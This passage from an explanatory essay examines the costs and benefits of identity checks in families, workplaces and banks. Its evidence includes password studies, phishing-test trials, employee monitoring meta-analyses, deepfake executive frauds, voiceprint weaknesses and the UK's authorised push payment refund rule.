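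In 2013, Skyler Hawk and colleagues published a three-year study of 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the teenagers' growing secrecy helped explain this. A parent who reads a daughter's messages may learn her plans for one evening but hear less from her over the following year.

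Asking can be useful. Robert Laird and colleagues found in 2010 that parents' questions could be associated with less antisocial behaviour among adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised. Location apps give parents a kind of information that Stattin and Kerr did not study in 2000. The apps show where a phone is, but not who is with its owner or whether she wants to come home. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues (2018) analysed 736 reviews of parental-control apps by children and teenagers, and 76% gave one star, the lowest rating. Contented children rarely write reviews, so the share of all young users who are this dissatisfied is probably lower.

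A family code word can be useful to a teenager too, as long as parents don't use it to check up on them. In 2017 the American writer Bert Fulks wrote that his children could text the letter X to a relative from any party they wanted to leave. The relative would call with an invented emergency and pick them up, and the parents promised not to ask questions. The children decided when to use the code and how much to explain afterwards.

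## Checks at work

Employees have to live with the identity checks their employer chooses, whereas a family can drop a code word that nobody likes. An office worker types passwords all day, receives fake scam emails from her security department, and may one day have to decide whether the finance director on her screen is real. Passwords mostly just take up time, because hardly anyone takes a login screen personally. Tests and monitoring can also reduce goodwill, because somebody decided to run them on the staff. When a junior employee asks a senior one to prove their identity, the junior bears much of the awkwardness.

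### Twenty-three logins a day

Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, asked 23 employees of a US government organisation to write down every login for 24 hours. They recorded 528, an average of 23 each, and something went wrong in 48 of them (9.1%). Half of those failures were typing mistakes.

The researchers estimated that a practised user needs about 10 seconds to enter a username and a password that meets the rules. At 23 logins a day, that comes to just under four minutes, or about 15 hours in a working year.

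The staff complained more about the interruption. One employee had to leave their desk to fetch a token (a gadget that displays a login code), got talking to somebody in the hallway, and came back only vaguely remembering the message they had meant to send. Computers locked after 15 minutes without activity, so another employee kept track of the time and touched the keyboard every ten. Sasse, Steves and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching tasks impairs concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. The effect must be fairly slight, since 23 interruptions at half an hour each would fill more than a working day.

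The checks also affected people who weren't logging in. Several employees refused a work laptop or stopped travelling with one because it meant more passwords, so colleagues waited days for their replies when they were away on business. Others stopped logging in from home, and one said they left a good idea until the next day because it wasn't worth fetching the token. The participants were volunteers in one organisation, and more than half were computing researchers, so the averages may not hold elsewhere. Fingerprint and face readers have also spread since 2014, although one participant who already had a fingerprint reader needed moisturiser to make it work.

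For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, Inglesant and Sasse (2010) collected password diaries from 32 staff at a university and a financial company. The university required a new password every four months and rejected any that resembled the previous twelve. Anyone who forgot it had to contact the helpdesk and wait up to two hours for the new one to work everywhere. Nine of the 15 university participants wrote the password down. The company required a change every 90 days but accepted small alterations, and none of its participants wrote down their main password. Some chose very weak passwords, such as the name of an object on the desk followed by a number.

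Company rules also required staff to lock their screens whenever they left their desks. Unlocking them accounted for 317 of the 982 password entries in the diaries, but staff said it hardly bothered them. They were coming back from a coffee or a similar break and had no train of thought to interrupt.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that people weigh the burden of a rule against its benefit to them, and that each person will put up with only so much effort for the employer's sake, a limit the researchers called the compliance budget. A rule uses up little or none of this budget if it takes no effort or plainly protects the person following it. Extra typing, things to remember and embarrassment in front of a customer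 use up more. Once people reach the limit, they start working around the rules.

The break-even rule evaluates each identity check separately, but an employee's checks all draw on the same limited willingness to comply, known as the compliance budget. Suppose an accounts clerk will tolerate ten minutes of security a day, and passwords take nine. If her employer then asks her to spend two minutes confirming each large payment by phone, she may well skip the call, although it protects far more money than the passwords do. Each password rule might pass the break-even test by itself and still do harm by leaving her too little patience for a better check. Beautement and colleagues suggest that managers can raise the limit to some extent, and that they should use the budget where compliance matters most.

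The budget is a metaphor drawn from interviews. Nobody seems to have measured it in minutes, or shown that people skip one check *because of* the others. For *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) interviewed 126 employees about why they broke security rules, and a prominent reason was that the rules seemed to conflict with getting work done. This is compatible with a budget, but an employee could skip every inconvenient check for that reason without keeping a running total. An employer could test the idea by abolishing one rule for a random half of the staff and seeing whether they obeyed the remaining rules more often than the other half.

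In *Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001) went through six months of helpdesk records at the British telephone company BT and found that ordinary users accounted for 91.7% of password resets. Security staff had blamed the rising number of resets on "repeat offenders", meaning employees who needed six or more a month. The BT employees surveyed had 16 passwords each on average.

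### Keeping a password from a colleague

The same researchers interviewed 17 people, ten of them at BT, about their attitudes to passwords. Many regarded sharing a password as a sign of trust, so a colleague who refused was "effectively telling you that they do not trust you". Locking the screen before leaving the desk for a few minutes could also suggest distrust of the person at the next desk. Interviewees described people who followed the rules as "paranoid" or "pedantic", and some who followed them described themselves that way.

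The employer wants Anna to prove her identity, which she can do only by keeping a secret from Ben, who has sat beside her for six years and has never given her a reason to distrust him. The signal of distrust therefore comes from Anna, the person the employer is trying to protect.

People often share passwords and accounts at work, though the evidence comes from small samples. In *Self-reported password sharing strategies* (2011), about 20% of respondents who had a work email password said they shared it with colleagues. In *'It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned'* (2022), Wang, Faklaris and colleagues found that 17 of the 23 people they interviewed at an American university shared work accounts, though some did so through an official password manager. Interviewees' reasons for sharing included trust in colleagues, saving money, thinking the risk was low, and putting research and other work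 first.

Much password sharing at work probably has more to do with convenience than affection. When somebody is ill, a colleague has to be able to open their files and look after their customers. If an employer gives each person a separate login without allowing for this, staff have to find their own solution. If money or data later goes missing, the login records show only which account was used, and several people may have known the password.

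*Pretty Good Persuasion* (Weirich and Sasse, 2001) argues that most organisations can't force people to take care with passwords and have to persuade them. Persuading Anna may not be enough if she still has to refuse Ben. A rule that binds everybody should make refusing easier, because she can tell him it isn't allowed. This is consistent with the Mannheim experiment, in which people rarely resented a control that had an obvious reason.

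But a rule can serve as an excuse only if people take it seriously. The interviewees at BT and elsewhere thought the password rules were unrealistic and commonly broken. Highly paid staff often felt too busy for the rules, and ignoring them had become a sign of seniority. In such an office, quoting the rule may sound like a pretext. It would be simpler to give Ben his own access to the shared files, so that he never has to ask.

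### When the employer plays the thief

In a phishing test, an employer poses as a criminal and sends its own staff fake scam emails to check their judgement, not their identity. An employee who clicks on the link is taken to a web page with the news that it was a test and advice on spotting the next one.

The largest randomised trials suggest that the advice achieves very little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The hospital divided them at random into five groups. Four received different kinds of training whenever they clicked, and the fifth got only an error page. Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, 13.8% of the untrained recipients clicked, against 12.0% of the others, a gap of 1.7 percentage points before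 rounding. The subject of the email mattered far more:

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (lowest and highest group) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

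Over eight months, 56% of staff clicked on at least one link. Annual security training made no measurable difference, since people who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last done it over a year before.

One reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

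Ho and colleagues also review earlier trials. In the largest, Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked *more* often than those who did not. In a later, smaller study by the same group, training helped a little, but an email that only warned of consequences for failing worked equally well. Many of the older studies that favoured training had no untrained group, so the improvement may have come from easier emails rather than learning. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) adds that many companies rely on records of who clicks repeatedly, which do not distinguish people who are always vulnerable from people whose behaviour has changed.

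### What the tests do to people

Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, measured how employees felt immediately after a phishing test. A manufacturer sent fake phishing emails to more than 16,000 people; 4,520 clicked and 3,034 used a button to report the message. A short questionnaire then appeared, and 309 of the clickers and 99 of the reporters completed it.

| Average answer | Clicked | Reported the email |
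|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1 to 10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1 to 10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in handling phishing emails (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Most of the gap in current stress between clickers and reporters may come from reporters' satisfaction at having caught the email, rather than from clickers being upset at failing the test. Clickers were no more stressed than they said they were on an ordinary day, while reporters were much calmer than usual. When asked directly, clickers did say they felt more stressed than before they clicked, but only slightly. The study had no comparison group that went without a test, and only about 5% of eligible people responded, so the most upset people may be missing.

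Some of the lost confidence may also be justified. One employee who clicked wrote that they had previously been sure they could recognise phishing emails. Another wrote of feeling "worthless within the company" and of needing to calm down before becoming ill. Even so, 84% of those who answered the open questions called the tests effective, mostly because they raised awareness, though employees can approve of a test that upsets them or doesn't work.

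How an employer runs phishing tests seems to matter more than whether it runs them. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that both punishment and compulsory training straight after a click harmed employees' wellbeing. It recommends a short form of training that did not. CREST's *phishing your staff* advises employers to be open about the tests, because secret ones feel like surveillance and make employees see the security team as an enemy. Staff at the San Diego hospital knew that tests took place but not when, and were assured that the results would not affect their jobs.

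The bait in a phishing test can cause more anger than the test itself. In 2021 the British rail company West Midlands Trains sent about 2,500 employees a test email that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and promised them a bonus. Anyone who clicked to read more received a warning about security. ITPro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* points out that some of the company's workers had caught Covid-19 at work and one had died. Employees expect cruelty from criminals, and an employer that uses criminals' methods invites the same resentment, even though, as defenders of such tests usually argue, a real criminal might use the same trick.

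Tests can also discourage colleagues from warning each other, which would be one of the best defences in a real attack. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of phishing tests, spread its participants over 30 groups to make such warnings less likely. Several employees whom Schöps and colleagues interviewed thought that people should not discuss a test while it was running.

A test of this kind may make people doubt genuine messages too. Nearly a third of the San Diego staff clicked on the vacation email, presumably because employers really do send emails about vacation. A low click rate could mean either that staff have become better at telling fake messages from genuine ones or that they have stopped opening messages from the personnel department.

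### Being watched

Many employers also monitor staff continuously by recording their calls, counting their keystrokes or tracking their location. Some monitoring is also an identity check, as when a delivery app makes couriers photograph their faces before they can work. Most monitoring is meant to check effort and honesty, so the people watched have more reason to feel doubted than someone who types a password.

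In 2022, Siegel, König and Lazar pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. They reported each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. It was also associated with slightly more bad behaviour at work, such as slacking or breaking rules (0.09).

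These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff and half of all the staff counted as stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 or 56 in every hundred monitored employees were stressed, compared with 44 or 45 in every hundred of the others. The performance result is worse news for employers, because monitoring that annoys people a little might be worth having if monitored employees worked better, but on average they don't.

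Ravid, White and colleagues pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They too found more stress under monitoring and no evidence of better performance. Employees had more favourable attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive, but every form of it raised stress.

These averages combine very different groups, from students typing in a laboratory to experienced call-centre staff, and they can hide cases where monitoring helps a great deal or does serious harm. They are broadly consistent with the laboratory games on control, where people did resent being controlled, but usually only modestly. Monitoring is unlikely to cause a revolt, but it is also unlikely to raise output.

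### Asking the boss for proof

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) after a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The others on the call were fakes made from pre-recorded material. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had been suspicious of the first message, which mentioned a secret transaction, but stopped worrying after seeing familiar faces on the call. The employee had in effect checked the callers' identities the way people always have, by face and voice.

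Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that the thieves had left the employee little room to check anything else. The deal was supposedly confidential, so the employee could not ask a colleague, and breaking off a live meeting to confirm who was present would have looked unprofessional. Ashraf, a security practitioner, calls this "decision compression" and offers four testable predictions about it, but so far they rest on one case that he has analysed in detail.

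In July 2024, a personal question stopped an attempted fraud at Ferrari. An executive received messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, followed by a phone call imitating Vigna's voice. The executive noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

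The question was a good one because it hardly sounded like a check. The real Vigna could have answered it quickly without feeling accused. But it depended on a relationship in which the chief executive recommends books. An employee in Hong Kong who has rarely spoken to the finance chief in London has no such question to ask, and junior staff are generally in that position.

Rank also makes asking harder because a boss decides on promotions and can make a subordinate regret an insult, whereas a daughter has no such power over her father. If one unusual request in a thousand is fake, a clerk who questions all of them risks annoying a real superior 999 times for each thief she stops. She risks this embarrassment to protect the company's money rather than her own. Herley's argument about users who ignore security advice applies to her too, except that she might lose her job over a large theft.

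Joinson, Hinds and Williams studied more than 60,000 simulated phishing emails sent to employees of a large organisation. Emails that invoked authority or urgency drew substantially more clicks, according to a summary of the study for the REF, the British assessment of university research. Senior people who ignore the rules make such emails more convincing. If the real finance director regularly demands payments without the paperwork, a fake one who does the same will seem authentic.

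Senior people fall for impersonation too. In February 2025 a caller who sounded like the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked several wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million. The following month a finance director in Singapore transferred about $499,000 after a video call with faked versions of the company's executives. The director became suspicious only when the callers asked for another $1.4 million, and the police recovered the first payment.

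Criminals also impersonate juniors. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, expected an attack in 2025 to cost it about £300 million in profit, and its chairman told members of parliament that the intruders had got in by impersonation. Criminals often ring a helpdesk posing as an employee who has forgotten a password. Strict password rules make these callers more believable, because the helpdesk gets the same request from honest employees all day and knows that they can't work until it lets them back in. In 2001 Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich described the reverse trick, in which a thief poses as the helpdesk and asks an employee for her password. This is hard to spot if the real helpdesk also asks for passwords.

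### What a call-back rule changes

A company can require staff to confirm unusual requests for money by calling back on a number from its own directory. This rule would very probably have stopped the Hong Kong transfers, since the real finance chief knew nothing about them.

A clerk who rings a director back to confirm a request is using the same technique as a father who redials his daughter. But when a rule requires the call, the clerk is no longer expressing an opinion about that particular request, and a director who has sent a genuine one expects the call.

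A director can undo a callback rule by snapping at the first clerk who rings back, because the others will soon hear about it. The rule also has to cover secret and urgent deals, where a director is most tempted to ask for an exception and a thief always will. Some companies also require a second employee to approve large payments. This gives the clerk somebody to consult, which a thief tries to prevent by demanding secrecy.

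Call-backs cost little compared with the losses they can prevent. If a company gets 2,000 unusual payment requests a year, and each call takes ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, the calls cost $20,000 a year. A loss like Arup's equals the cost of 1,280 years of calls. The rule is therefore worth having if it prevents one such loss in that time, and companies large enough to lose $25 million probably face a higher risk than that. This estimate leaves out deals that fail because a director could not be reached.

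Ashraf predicts that criminals will learn to intercept the call-backs, for example by arranging for a cloned voice to answer. Calling a number from the directory is safer than calling one in the thief's email, but a thief who has already broken into the company's systems may be able to change the directory.

### Who pays for the time

Employers have an incentive to check too much if the burden falls on their staff. In the United States, whether it does depends partly on whether waiting for a check counts as paid work. Two well-known rulings on this question concern searches for stolen goods, but the same question applies to identity checks.

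In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), workers at Nevada warehouses that handled goods for Amazon said they waited about 25 minutes without pay to be searched after each shift, or roughly 100 hours over a full working year. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. Federal law lets employers leave such time unpaid unless the activity is "integral and indispensable" to the main job, and the company could have abolished the searches without affecting the workers' job of fetching and packing products. On this reasoning, workers have a weaker claim to pay for a check if it has little to do with their work. The workers also argued that the company could have shortened the wait by hiring more screeners or staggering the shifts, but the court told them to raise that in negotiations with their employer.

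Courts can reach a different result for logins under the same test. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that call-centre workers in Nevada were working while they started up their computers, because they needed the computers to take calls.

State law can be more generous to workers than federal law. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), employees of Apple's shops in California had to clock out and then wait while a manager or guard searched their bags and checked any Apple devices they were carrying. The employees estimated that this usually took between 5 and 20 minutes, and longer on the busiest days. California counts time under the employer's control as working time, so the state's Supreme Court ruled that Apple had to pay for it. The ruling also gives shop managers a reason to shorten the wait by having a second person do searches. Apple had argued that staff could avoid the search by leaving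 their bags and iPhones at home, but the court found this hard to reconcile with Apple's own description of the iPhone as an integral part of everybody's life.

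## Checks on customers

Nobody pays a customer for the time she spends proving who she is. She can move her account, but the next bank will ask much the same questions. On an ordinary call, she waits, gives a name or account number, and then tells an agent her date of birth, her postcode and perhaps the amount of a recent payment. If her answers match the bank's records, the agent deals with her request. If they don't, he may try other questions before sending her to a branch or asking her to ring again when she has found her papers.

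### Who passes the security questions

When banks verify customers by asking them questions, they call it knowledge-based authentication. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Still Effective?* (2013), this method assumes that anyone who knows the correct answers must be the account holder. But customers forget answers, and thieves can often find them in stolen data. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, reports that 78% of US data breaches in 2025 exposed full Social Security numbers.

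Many of the published failure rates come from Pindrop, which sells voice-recognition software to call centres and so gains when banks lose faith in security questions. Security Magazine describes Pindrop's 2022 case studies of three institutions, at each of which fraudsters passed more than a quarter of the time. At one, fraudsters passed 92% of the time and genuine customers only 46%.

If those figures held generally, a caller who passed the questions would be more likely to be a thief than one who failed. Companies flagged one in 750 banking calls as potentially fraudulent, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). If one caller in 750 were a thief, thieves would make up about one in 375 of the callers who passed and about one in 5,000 of those who failed.

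That case is probably extreme. A company can count only the fraudsters it has recognised, and these may include many professionals who call repeatedly using a stolen file. Honest customers also do better elsewhere. Pindrop cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 10% to 30% of customers fail at the first attempt. Forrester, another research firm, reported a false rejection rate of 25% at one North American bank.

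Even if only 25% of honest callers fail the questions, and half of thieves do, a bank with one thief in 750 callers rejects about 375 honest customers for each thief it stops. Assuming that half of thieves fail is generous, since Pindrop found that more than half pass. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Anti-Fraud Measures Don't Work as Well as You Think*, written by a vendor's employee, reports one fraudulent call in 7,390 at a sample of insurers. At that rate, the same questions would reject about 3,700 honest callers for each thief stopped.

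Every firm in a survey published by Pindrop asked callers at least three questions to check their identity. If three questions take half a minute, then for each thief who calls the bank, honest callers spend a total of about six hours answering them.

### "My voice is my password"

Voiceprint login seemed to remove most of this friction. Software compares the caller's voice with a stored model, much as a father recognises his daughter's voice. According to Halifax's *Voice ID*, a customer of the British bank enrols by ringing, proving her identity "in the usual way", and repeating the phrase "My voice is my password" several times. On later calls she no longer has to remember extra security information.

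HSBC (2020) said that its British arm's voice ID system had stopped £208 million of attempted fraud since January of that year. Behr reported in *HSBC Voice ID System Cuts Telephone Banking Fraud in Half* that the system had identified more than 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million. That is about £23,000 a call, so the bank may have counted all the money in the accounts that thieves tried to reach, which is more than they would have stolen.

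In 2023 Joseph Cox, a writer for Vice, used a cloned voice to break into his own account at Lloyds Bank. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how he uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free service and made some adjustments. The synthetic voice gave him access to his balances and recent transactions. One man's test on his own account can't show how often the trick works, but it does show that the bank's spoken passphrase gives little protection, since every customer says the same words and a thief knows in advance what to make the clone say.

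In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. He said he was terrified that some institutions still accepted them, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. The ABA Banking Journal reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial firms rose about twentyfold in 2024, though the total could still be small if there were few before.

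Amazon withdrew the voiceprint service it offered to call centres on 20 May 2026. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) blamed poor investment, and Amazon pointed its customers to another supplier, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against the technology. Lloyds, Bank of Scotland and Halifax, which belong to the same group, still offered voice login in 2026. Lloyds still told customers that only they could get into their accounts by voice. Cox had disproved this for his own account three years earlier, though the bank may have strengthened the system since then.

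Voice login also depends on the questions it was supposed to replace. If the voice doesn't match, perhaps because of background noise or a sore throat, Bank of Scotland asks for a security number or password, or asks security questions. A thief who has bought the answers can therefore fail the voice check on purpose and answer the questions instead. A thief who passes "the usual way" before the customer has enrolled might even register his own voice.

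### When the bank rings the customer

Sometimes the bank calls the customer. The caller says he is from the fraud team and asks for her date of birth and postcode before he will explain why he called. He has a good reason to ask, because he must not discuss her account with anyone else who answers. But she can't tell whether he is from the bank, because a thief could say the same things.

When a bank rings a customer about her blocked card and asks security questions, she can answer them and have the card unblocked in two minutes. If she refuses, she has to hang up, find the bank's number, wait in a queue and answer the same questions anyway. After a few genuine calls, she learns that it is sensible to give an unexpected caller from the bank what he asks for. When a thief rings with the same script, she gives him her date of birth and postcode, which he can use to answer the security questions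 when he rings the bank pretending to be her.

No experiment seems to have measured how much banks' genuine calls help fraudsters who pose as banks, but some evidence suggests that impostors benefit from a bank's authority. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, a study of a warning that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent to customers over 40 in 2020, raises the possibility that the people who heed a bank's warnings are the same people who set them aside when a fraudster claims to be the bank.

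Bank of Scotland promises never to ring customers and ask them to repeat their voice passphrase. Customers don't have to judge whether a caller is genuine, since anyone who rings and asks for the phrase is a thief. A bank that asks customers for their date of birth when it rings them can't make the same promise about dates of birth.

A company could also prove its own identity to the customer first. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 780 small-business owners in Nigeria who belonged to the network of Amana Market, a digital platform for farm trade. They judged whether 20 invented messages were genuine. A code by which the company could authenticate its messages did not make participants significantly more willing to respond to genuine ones.

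Lessons of up to 25 minutes on spotting fraud did not measurably improve people's judgement either, but they made people more confident in it and more trusting of digital finance. The experiment may have been too small to detect modest gains, and judging invented messages is calmer than answering a real call. Still, a code helps only customers who think to look for it, and families have the same problem with code words.

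When a customer gets a call that appears to be from her bank, her safest course is to hang up and ring the number on her card. Some organisations make calling back awkward, as the Social Security Administration does with its PIN. Others can now confirm in their app that a call is genuine.

### Asking why a customer wants her own money

Identity checks can't stop fraud in which a thief persuades a customer to send him money, which the British call *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud. She has the right voice, password and phone because she really is the customer. The bank doubts her judgement instead, as adult children do when they look through a parent's statements. So it asks what the payment is for, shows a warning, or holds the money for a while. A thief can prepare her for all of this, for example by telling her how to answer the bank's questions.

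*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested such steps on nearly 9,000 British adults. The study was funded by the body that set up open banking, a system that lets other companies start payments from a customer's account. Each participant used a simulated banking app to handle three payment requests: a builder's invoice, a laptop advertised on Facebook and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was a fraud, and participants had an incentive to pay the other two.

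The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the app. Some versions showed warnings only on payments that looked risky. Some added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Honest payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings on risky payments only | No significant change | 65% |
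| Ordinary warnings plus buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings on risky payments only, plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

Most of the effect came from the buttons. Perhaps a person who has begun to doubt a caller finds it easier to press "save for later" than to abandon the payment. Wording that stressed how much people could lose helped a little, except with the tax bill, where people may have feared the tax authority more than the loss. The wording also had no significant effect on people who met the fraud in their third task, when they had already seen the warnings, but the buttons still worked.

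People rated the version of the app with every addition, including the buttons, highest overall for ease and safety, and no version took significantly longer to use. So customers don't necessarily resent a check that leaves the decision to them. However, the share of honest payments completed was 23 percentage points lower among participants aged 65 or over than among those under 25, while the older group fell for only slightly fewer frauds.

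A bank can't expect the same results with its own customers, because a third of the payments in the trial were fraudulent. If only one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, the best version of the app would postpone about 3,900 honest payments for each fraud it prevented. That figure probably overstates the harm. The researchers had told participants that some requests might not be legitimate, which made them warier than usual, and customers can make a postponed payment the next day.

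Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written for the British payments regulator, also recommends fewer and better-targeted warnings, since people learn to click past those they see constantly. It relies partly on the same trial. It adds that a warning at the moment of payment may come too late, when the buyer has made up her mind and wants to get it over with.

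A hold on a payment temporarily takes the decision away from the customer. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains. When the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, consulted on guidance for these holds, some respondents feared delays to honest payments, and others feared that a list of warning signs would lead banks to hold every payment that matched one.

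Customers are sceptical of holds too. Finextra published a late-2024 survey of 2,000 British adults in which a third said they read payment warnings and 75% thought 72-hour delays were ineffective. A fraud-prevention company paid for the survey, and people's opinions are poor evidence of whether delays work.

### The British refund rule

Until October 2024, whether a British victim of APP fraud got her money back depended largely on her bank. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68% of customers' losses. Banks outside the code, excluding one with its own guarantee, refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Payment Expert (2026) reports a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst refund rates among the 14 largest banking groups.

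Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to repay most people who are tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim. The rule covers Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday transfers, and the Bank of England set similar requirements for large same-day transfers. Very small firms and charities qualify too. A bank may withhold up to £100, and it can refuse customers who took too little care, for example by ignoring relevant warnings, unless they were vulnerable.

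In the 18 months to 31 March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, of which 301,500 were in scope, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's latest figures (PSR, 2026). Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the in-scope claims. This excludes losses that the rule does not cover, such as payments abroad. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had been careless. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that refunds for all confirmed APP fraud rose from 54% of losses to 65%.

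The refund rule also changes which checks are worthwhile for a bank. When customers bore 46% of the losses, banks had reason to check too little. Now banks bear more of the losses, while honest customers still put up with the delay and annoyance. A bank that considers only its own finances will therefore keep adding questions even when further ones do more harm than good, and stop only when customers complain or leave.

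Banks added checks. Frontier found that those outside the old code, whose liability rose most, were more likely to report significant new measures. Over the first year, losses to comparable frauds fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. They fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates, which Frontier takes as a sign that the rule caused the drop. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next anyway, which weakens this evidence.

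UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disputes this account. Seers reported for Reuters that, by UK Finance's count, losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. That count includes business and international payments and uses the date when a bank closes a claim, whereas Frontier uses the date of the fraud. Frontier also counted only losses reported within six months, which misses many romance scams. UK Finance says romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being defrauded.

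Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule leaves out. Losses on these grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025, more than half of the £73 million fall. Banks' other costs, such as fraud prevention and handling claims, rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. That leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million, before counting the time honest customers spent answering extra questions. If all of the growth in international losses was displaced fraud, the gain becomes a net loss.

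But being cheated also damages trust. In the regulator's survey of victims, 49% said they trusted other people less afterwards, and 21% felt depressed or anxious. Frontier estimates that there are about 34,800 fewer scams a year, so if the survey is representative, about 17,000 people a year have avoided a loss of trust in others.

### Honest payments held up

Nobody knows how many genuine payments banks now delay. Frontier asked banks how often they hold payments and how many of those are genuine, but they gave it no comparable figures. The regulator's refund data do not cover held payments. UK Finance has acknowledged that some false alarms are unavoidable and that it does not collect figures on the frauds its members prevent.

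In interviews with Frontier, one bank said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen" and called the result an annoyance and a nuisance. Another worried that a hold could make business customers miss a payday. A third said that genuine payments now triggered its controls less often than at first. The ombudsman who handles complaints about banks reported relatively few about delays, and some customers came to accept a hold once they understood why the bank had stepped in.

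One bank said that it focused its checks on customers likely to fall for scams, including "the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". This spares most customers the checks, but it singles out some older people for their age, and a 78-year-old may well notice that her son can send similar sums without being questioned. The trial suggests that people her age already abandon many legitimate payments. Another bank instead focused on cryptocurrency and international transfers.

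Victims who claim refunds can also face suspicion. Someone who works with victims told Frontier of a woman who felt the bank had treated her worse than the criminal had, because it demanded so much information while she was still distressed.

### Customers who give up

The best evidence that checks drive customers away again comes from the trial, in which even the most effective app put people off some honest payments. There is similar evidence, on a small scale, from real payments. When one British bank began requiring a card reader for a customer's first open-banking payment to a shop, the share of payments that customers completed fell by about 10 percentage points. However, this figure comes from a single company with an interest in smoother payments, and Frontier found no clear sign that such steps had slowed the growth of open banking overall.

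National Australia Bank's customers abandoned more than $195 million of payments after seeing alerts in the six months to March 2025, according to BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software. The total includes both fraudulent payments and legitimate ones, so it doesn't show whether the alerts did more good than harm.

Among members of the consumer group Which? who have a bank account, 21% were satisfied with phone banking and 73% with online banking. Members blamed their dissatisfaction with phone banking on longer waits and less personal service. The figures do not measure how much security questions contributed.

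There is little sign that the refund rule has discouraged people from sending money. Faster Payments carried 12% more transactions in the first year after the rule took effect. Good experiences with refunds may have helped, since one consumer group reported that 71% of the victims it supported trusted their banks more because of the scheme. Customers who dislike the extra questions also have little to gain by switching banks, because the rule gives other British banks the same reason to ask them.

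## Honest people who fail the check

A customer who abandons a payment in irritation can finish it the next day, but one whom the bank has mistaken for an impostor may have nothing better to offer on a second try, because she has already given her real face, fingerprint or answers. How often this mistake happens depends partly on the threshold set for accepting a match.

### Choosing the cutoff

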